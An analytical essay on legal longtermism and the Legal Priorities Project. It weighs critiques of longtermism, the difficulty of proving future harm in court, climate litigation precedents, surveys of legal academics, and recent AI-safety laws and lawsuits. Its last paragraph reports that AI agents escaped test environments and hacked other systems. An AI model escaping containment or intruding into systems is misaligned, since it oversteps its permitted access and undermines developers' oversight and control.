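Critics of longtermism object mainly to what it might lead people to neglect. Émile Torres argued in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) that anyone who weighs today's disasters against an immense possible future can come to see even terrible suffering as minor. The philosopher Kieran Setiya gave a numerical example in *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022). Suppose you can either save a million people now or reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million, when at least eight trillion future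 lives are at stake. The second option saves at least eight million lives on average, so a longtermist who compares only these numbers should let the million die.

The advocates can fairly reply that most of them doubted the strong longtermism that Setiya criticizes in his example, and that they were trying to prevent catastrophes that would kill living people. They expected the poor to suffer most, and an LPP report noted that some harms "may be readily avoided and mitigated locally by those with resources." One participant wanted to "treat everyone as equal, not just in space, but also in time." Bliss adds that, according to a 2021 estimate, effective altruists still gave more money to global health and poverty than to any other cause.

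This answers the charge of indifference better than that of neglect. A lawyer who spends a year on AI policy can't spend that year fighting evictions, however much they care about tenants. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the uncertain estimates behind the advocates' method, and tenants have no part in making those estimates.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp objected to who makes such choices. They argued that the field relied too heavily on moral views that few people share, although its conclusions could affect everyone. Bliss says the public backlash against the movement rested on a "very shallow and deeply inaccurate view" of the community. That doesn't answer Cremer and Kemp, who knew the community from working at research centers on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge.

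Bliss's own evidence partly supports them. He cites surveys of effective altruists in which 71% of respondents were male and 87% were white in 2019, with a median age of twenty-eight. In 2020, about 70% were male and 76% were white, with a median age of twenty-seven. The white share fell so much in one year that a change in the survey or its respondents may explain some of the drop. The surveys also cover all of Effective Altruism, and Bliss gives no such breakdown for the people he interviewed. He found LPP more international than most groups in the field. Its executive director taught law in Mexico, for example. But participants still thought the wider community had too many people from rich countries.

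Bliss's most hopeful example is a fellowship in Nairobi, where a Kenyan member of LPP taught about sixty law students for eleven weeks. At first, some found longtermism "almost ridiculous" in a country with so much poverty, hunger and corruption. By the end, according to the organizer's survey, they rated people in the far future as the cause most deserving concern. Several went on to other positions focused on existential risk.

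The fellowship shows that these ideas can appeal to people far from Oxford, but the organizer ran both the course and the survey, and students may have known which answer their teacher hoped for. More importantly, Bliss reports changes in the students' views but none in LPP's. To show that LPP was accountable to people in Nairobi, he would need a case in which their objections changed its plans. Participants had also met diplomats from poorer countries who resisted proposals on existential risk, because they distrusted the rich countries where the idea began and had more urgent problems at home. Those diplomats answer to living people, at least indirectly, and their resistance is the kind of feedback that internal accountability lacks.

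Bliss wants the movement to keep diversifying, and he thinks it would benefit from including people who already live in relatively dystopian conditions. More varied members would probably notice mistakes that current members miss, and could make the group more persuasive to lawmakers. But Bell's history shows that diversity has limits as a remedy. Bell and Nathaniel Jones were both Black, yet each put integration ahead of what some Black parents were asking for. A movement can recruit from around the world and still choose only people who already accept its way of setting priorities.

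Outsiders would have more influence if they held a formal position that the advocates did not control. Tyler John and William MacAskill have proposed citizens' panels with an explicit mandate to represent future generations. These panels might misjudge what people in 2300 will want, but LPP would not choose their members.

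## Uncertain harm and public support: comparisons with civil rights and environmental campaigns

The parents in Leake County had already lost their school when they went to see Derrick Bell. They knew what had happened, who had done it, and what they wanted back. Existential advocates try to prevent an injury that nobody has suffered yet and that, in the worst case, would leave nobody to sue. This limits what they can prove in court and makes it harder to persuade large numbers of people to join them.

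### Proving a harm that has not happened

One of Bliss's participants called a cut in risk from 15% to 10% a major win, but such a cut would leave almost no evidence. An observer might start out thinking it equally likely that the advocates achieved this cut and that they achieved nothing. If the period then passes without a catastrophe, which had a 90% chance if they succeeded and an 85% chance if they failed, the observer should be only about 51% confident that they succeeded. It would be just as hard to show that the advocates prevented a catastrophe, because even if the cut was real, 85 of every 90 cases without a catastrophe would have avoided one anyway, which leaves a one-in-eighteen chance that the advocates made the difference.

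Civil courts usually decide facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning that a claim must be more likely true than false. A claim about a serious danger can fail this test. Suppose a careless AI developer raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 15%. With eight billion people alive, that increase amounts to 400 million deaths on average. Yet beforehand, a plaintiff couldn't show that extinction was likely. Afterward, even if a court still existed, the chance that the carelessness caused the extinction would be only one in three, so the plaintiff would lose.

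Standing is a further obstacle in American federal courts, where plaintiffs must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A future injury counts only if it is imminent or the risk of it is substantial. Plaintiffs will find these requirements hard to meet for a danger that everyone shares and that experts can estimate only to within several orders of magnitude.

Lawyers can avoid much of this difficulty by proving a different fact. If a law requires laboratories to run a safety test, a court only has to decide whether the laboratory ran it. Bliss's participants distinguished such narrow cases from broader ones that would establish rights for future generations. They worried that judges lack "formal training in quantitative subjects," but judges would need less of it to decide a narrow case. Someone has to pass the safety law first, however, which is a good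 reason for lawyers to work on legislation.

### Living claimants in the climate cases

Environmental lawyers have also sued over future harm. Bliss cites their victories as a sign that courts may be willing to enforce protections for future generations, but the judgments are less useful to advocates than this suggests.

In its 2021 order on Germany's climate law, the Federal Constitutional Court noted that the complainants, some of whom lived in Bangladesh and Nepal, were asserting their own rights and not those of unborn persons or future generations, "neither of whom enjoy subjective fundamental rights." A subjective right is one that its holder can enforce in court. The constitution obliges the German state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, but nobody can bring a constitutional complaint based on that obligation alone.

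The claimants won with an argument about their own later lives. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so any limit on warming leaves a fixed budget of further emissions. The law allowed Germany to use up much of its share by 2030. The constitution would then require drastic cuts, and the claimants would lose much of their freedom to do things such as travel and heat their homes. Because the law was already partly determining that loss, they could bring their complaint immediately. The court refused to dismiss the danger just because it lay in the future, especially where "a course of events, once embarked upon, can no longer be corrected."

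That last point could help existential advocates, since extinction is irreversible. The rest of the argument would be harder to apply to AI, because scientists can estimate how much warming a ton of carbon dioxide causes, but nobody has a comparable budget for AI development. The court upheld only part of the complaint. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the law was defective because it lacked sufficient targets after 2030. The judges found no breach of the state's duty to avert threats of "catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions."

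They took that phrase from a 2010 order that is closer to the advocates' problem. A woman had complained that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, might create black holes and destroy the Earth. The court rejected her complaint, reasoning that she still had to give a coherent account of how the experiments could cause even a harm of that size. A lawyer who multiplies a tiny probability by eight billion lives should expect the same result, but would have a better chance by explaining step by step how a system might escape its developers' control.

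Dutch law allowed Urgenda, the environmental foundation that brought the best-known Dutch case, to sue in the public interest. In 2019 the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the government to cut emissions, relying on the rights to life and to respect for private life. The appeal court had found that people already alive would suffer from climate change, so it did not need to decide whether Urgenda could also act for future generations.

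In *Juliana v. United States*, the climate scientist James Hansen sued as guardian for future generations, alongside twenty-one young people and an environmental group. A divided federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2020. The majority accepted that government policy had contributed to concrete injuries suffered by some of the young plaintiffs, but did not accept that judges could remedy them by designing and supervising a national plan to phase out fossil fuels. It therefore did not need to decide whether future generations could be plaintiffs. In March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to revive the case.

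Redressability would be a problem for AI cases too. A judge can order one company not to release a product, but this may do little for humanity if a competitor releases a similar one a month later. The German judges were more willing to accept partial remedies. They acknowledged that Germany could not stop climate change alone but still expected it to contribute.

Accounts differ on whether any court has granted standing to future generations. The Environmental Law Institute lists a handful that have, including the Philippine Supreme Court in the 1990s, while Harris, summarizing research for the EA Forum, writes that future generations have never been allowed to sue. The Philippine case fits both accounts, because living children brought it for themselves and for generations to come.

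Lawyers currently have a better chance of winning with a living plaintiff, but the law may still develop. The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) maintain that human rights law "does not limit itself to present generations." In *‘For You Will (Still) Be Here Tomorrow’*, Bertram (2022) compared ten climate suits and found courts increasingly willing to take on disputes between generations.

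### From governments to companies

Germany's parliament amended its climate law three months after the court's order. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* reports that the amendment moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045 and raised the required cut for 2030 from 55% to 65% of 1990 emissions. A later government weakened the law by removing binding targets for sectors such as transport, and Germanwatch and Greenpeace responded with a new constitutional complaint. According to Stiftung Forum Recht's *5 years since the climate resolution*, more than 54,000 people have joined the complaint and the court has not yet ruled. In January 2026 another environmental group won a Federal Administrative Court order requiring the government to expand its climate program.

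Campaigners have had less success against companies, which matters because companies build most advanced AI. In March 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to make BMW and Mercedes-Benz stop selling combustion-engine cars from 2030 (AFP, *German court rejects landmark climate case against BMW, Mercedes*, 2026). The claimants had tried to extend the 2021 ruling from the state to private firms. The law firm Freshfields notes that a Dutch appeal court also overturned a lower court's judgment against Shell, which Bliss had cited as applying a duty of care to future generations.

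A third case shows how a court may treat a small probability. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE over the danger that a melting glacier would flood his home. In 2025, Avosetta reports, the appeal court in Hamm recognized in principle that a large emitter could be liable. But it dismissed his claim after an expert put the chance of a flood reaching the house at about 1% over thirty years. For one house, 1% may well be too small to justify an order. Existential advocates would say that a 1% chance of human extinction should be more than enough, but they would need a judge who agrees that the required probability should fall as the harm grows.

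### What legal academics think

Two founders of LPP asked legal academics about these questions. They surveyed 516 people at leading universities in the English-speaking world. About 89% were professors and 80% were at least somewhat liberal, according to Harris, and relatively few came from Asia or Africa. The Environmental Law Institute gives the share who saw a reasonable basis in existing law for granting standing to each of several groups:

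| Group | Share who saw a reasonable legal basis |
|---|---|
| People within the country | 99% |
| People outside it | 90% |
| The environment | 74% |
| People living up to 100 years from now | 68% |
| Non-human animals | 59% |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 51% |

These figures are surprisingly high, but they are weak evidence of who would win. Lawyers often see a reasonable basis for the losing side of a case, and the academics might have found equally good arguments against standing.

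Martinez and Winter (2022) report in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* that 74.5% of the academics surveyed thought the law could predictably and feasibly influence the world more than a century from now. The figure for a thousand years was 40.9%. The academics were most optimistic about climate change, at 84%, and least optimistic about AI, at 56%. The survey took place before ChatGPT was released and before most countries had passed any law on advanced AI, so the answers might be different now.

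The academics also thought the law should protect people in the far future two and a half to three times as much as it does. A separate survey of more than 1,000 American adults gave similar results among liberals and conservatives. Martinez and Winter conclude that legal longtermism has a "democratic mandate." That overstates the results, because respondents rated the protection they wanted on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave up nothing by choosing a high number. A mandate would require voters to accept higher prices or slower medical research in exchange for safety. Still, the surveys suggest that the advocates may find more sympathy outside their own circle than they expect, which makes seeking public support more reasonable.

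### Marriage equality and integrated advocacy

Scott Cummings's best example of integrated advocacy is the campaign for same-sex marriage. As Bliss summarizes it, campaigners used local legislative fights to change "hearts and minds," and the resulting public demand made it easier for judges to issue a bold ruling and for everyone else to accept it.

The Hawaii lawsuit that Evan Wolfson joined shows what can go wrong without that support. After Hawaii's Supreme Court sided with the couples in 1993, Congress passed a law denying federal recognition to same-sex marriages, and Hawaii's voters amended the state constitution to let the legislature ban them. Wolfson later founded Freedom to Marry, which combined litigation with state campaigns and public persuasion. Gallup found that Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015, the year of the U.S. Supreme Court's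 ruling.

Legal change can come before public support. Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples in 2004 because its highest court required it, and the weddings probably helped to change minds elsewhere. This history therefore favors working in several places at once over waiting for a majority. The marriage campaign also depended on personal contact of a kind that existential advocates lack. Gay couples could introduce themselves to neighbors and legislators, and many voters discovered that they already knew one.

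LPP accepted part of Cummings's advice. An internal report recommended pairing lawsuits with legislation, research, education and work on public opinion. It also noted that even a defeat in court can draw attention to a problem, attract donors and bring people into a movement, though LPP's members were much less sure that they wanted a movement.

### The case for staying small

Many of the advocates thought a small group of experts could do more by talking directly to lawmakers and judges. They feared that "going broad" would turn existential risk into a partisan issue and weaken their method. Bliss adds that the issue may not require a mass movement the way civil rights did. Racial equality depends partly on how millions of people treat one another every day, whereas a few governments and companies could do most of what is needed to make AI safer.

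The advocates' own experience with politicians undermines this argument. One estimated that 99.5% of policymakers don't realistically think humans could go extinct in the next hundred years. Another said elected officials have no time because people are "hounding them" every second of the day. An expert with a good memo has to compete with those people for officials' attention, and officials would have more reason to read the memo if some of the constituents pressing them were worried about AI.

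A movement also needs what sociologists call mobilizing frames, ways of presenting an issue that make many people want to act. According to Bliss, successful frames tend to offer strong emotion, confidence and a shared identity, and often a clear opponent. The advocates' norms discourage nearly all of this. For example, in 2021 Cullen O'Keefe, a contributor to LPP's research agenda, asked on the EA Forum what a longtermist flag might look like, but worried that having one would encourage ideological loyalty and stifle criticism.

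Some in the field had tried stronger methods, such as a short film released in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks. In the film, swarms of tiny drones hunt and kill people. Most of Bliss's participants disliked this approach because they thought fear would pull the movement toward smaller and more immediate dangers. The film partly supports their view, since it is about autonomous weapons rather than extinction. But people who join because of a smaller danger may later take an interest in a larger one, and laws against the smaller danger can help with the larger one.

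Bliss does not decide how large the movement should become. He expects its culture to adapt and compromise as it grows, but he wants it to keep a core of advocates who remain relatively uncompromising about the method. This makes sense as a division of labor, because protesters and analysts need different habits. But it could also reproduce the arrangement Bell criticized, in which a few experts choose the goals and the larger public mainly supplies pressure. Bliss does not explain how the wider movement could overrule the core.

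### Legal and political action since 2024

By the time Bliss finished the article, protesters had held just over a dozen demonstrations about AI safety. Some protesters have since become more confrontational. Members of Stop AI blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In 2025 San Francisco's public defender, who represented them, subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The protesters hoped to persuade a jury that the danger of extinction justified what they did. Their lawyers were raising existential risk in court to keep living clients out of jail.

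Legislators have been more receptive than courts. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill by Senator Scott Wiener requiring safety precautions for the largest AI models. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode, a youth advocacy organization founded by a teenager, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in 2025 he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law that year. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

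These laws ease the problem of proof, because a prosecutor can show that a company failed to report an incident without estimating the probability of extinction. Encode's role also suggests that Bliss was right to wonder about a youth movement. Young people can't speak for someone born in 2300, but, much like the claimants in the German climate case, they will live with the consequences of AI policy for longer than the people who write it.

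The most prominent lawsuits have involved harm that has already happened. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her son's suicide, and Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after their son's. Both families alleged that a chatbot had contributed to the death, and the Tech Justice Law Project helped represent them. A judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. Cases like these could make developers more careful, but they began as tort cases usually do, with a client and a recent injury. The decision to settle was Garcia's, and it meant giving up a possible precedent.

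A dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure came closer to existential advocacy. OpenAI began as a charity with a duty to benefit humanity, and in 2024 it planned to free its business from the charity's control. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, helped organize a public letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Twelve former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, filed a brief opposing the plan in a lawsuit by Elon Musk. After discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would keep control.

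This was a clever way around the problem of standing. An attorney general can enforce a charity's purposes on the public's behalf, so nobody had to show a personal injury or find a client who does not yet exist. It is less clear whether this reduced the risk from AI. Critics thought the final arrangement left the charity too weak, and the advocates would have to consider what the officials might have done without them.

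AI risk is less neglected than it was when LPP chose it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Some tasks may still lack lawyers, such as drafting rules for models that companies use only internally. But neglect is now a weaker reason for the advocates to favor AI over engineered pandemics than it was in 2022, though better opportunities to change the law may make up for this.

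The risk has also become less speculative. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, and in December Reuters relayed a report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies. The owner of a hacked system has an ordinary injury and could sue. The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of their systems on a small scale. They don't show how likely a larger failure is to kill everyone, so a lawyer who seeks a remedy based on that risk still has to argue from estimates.
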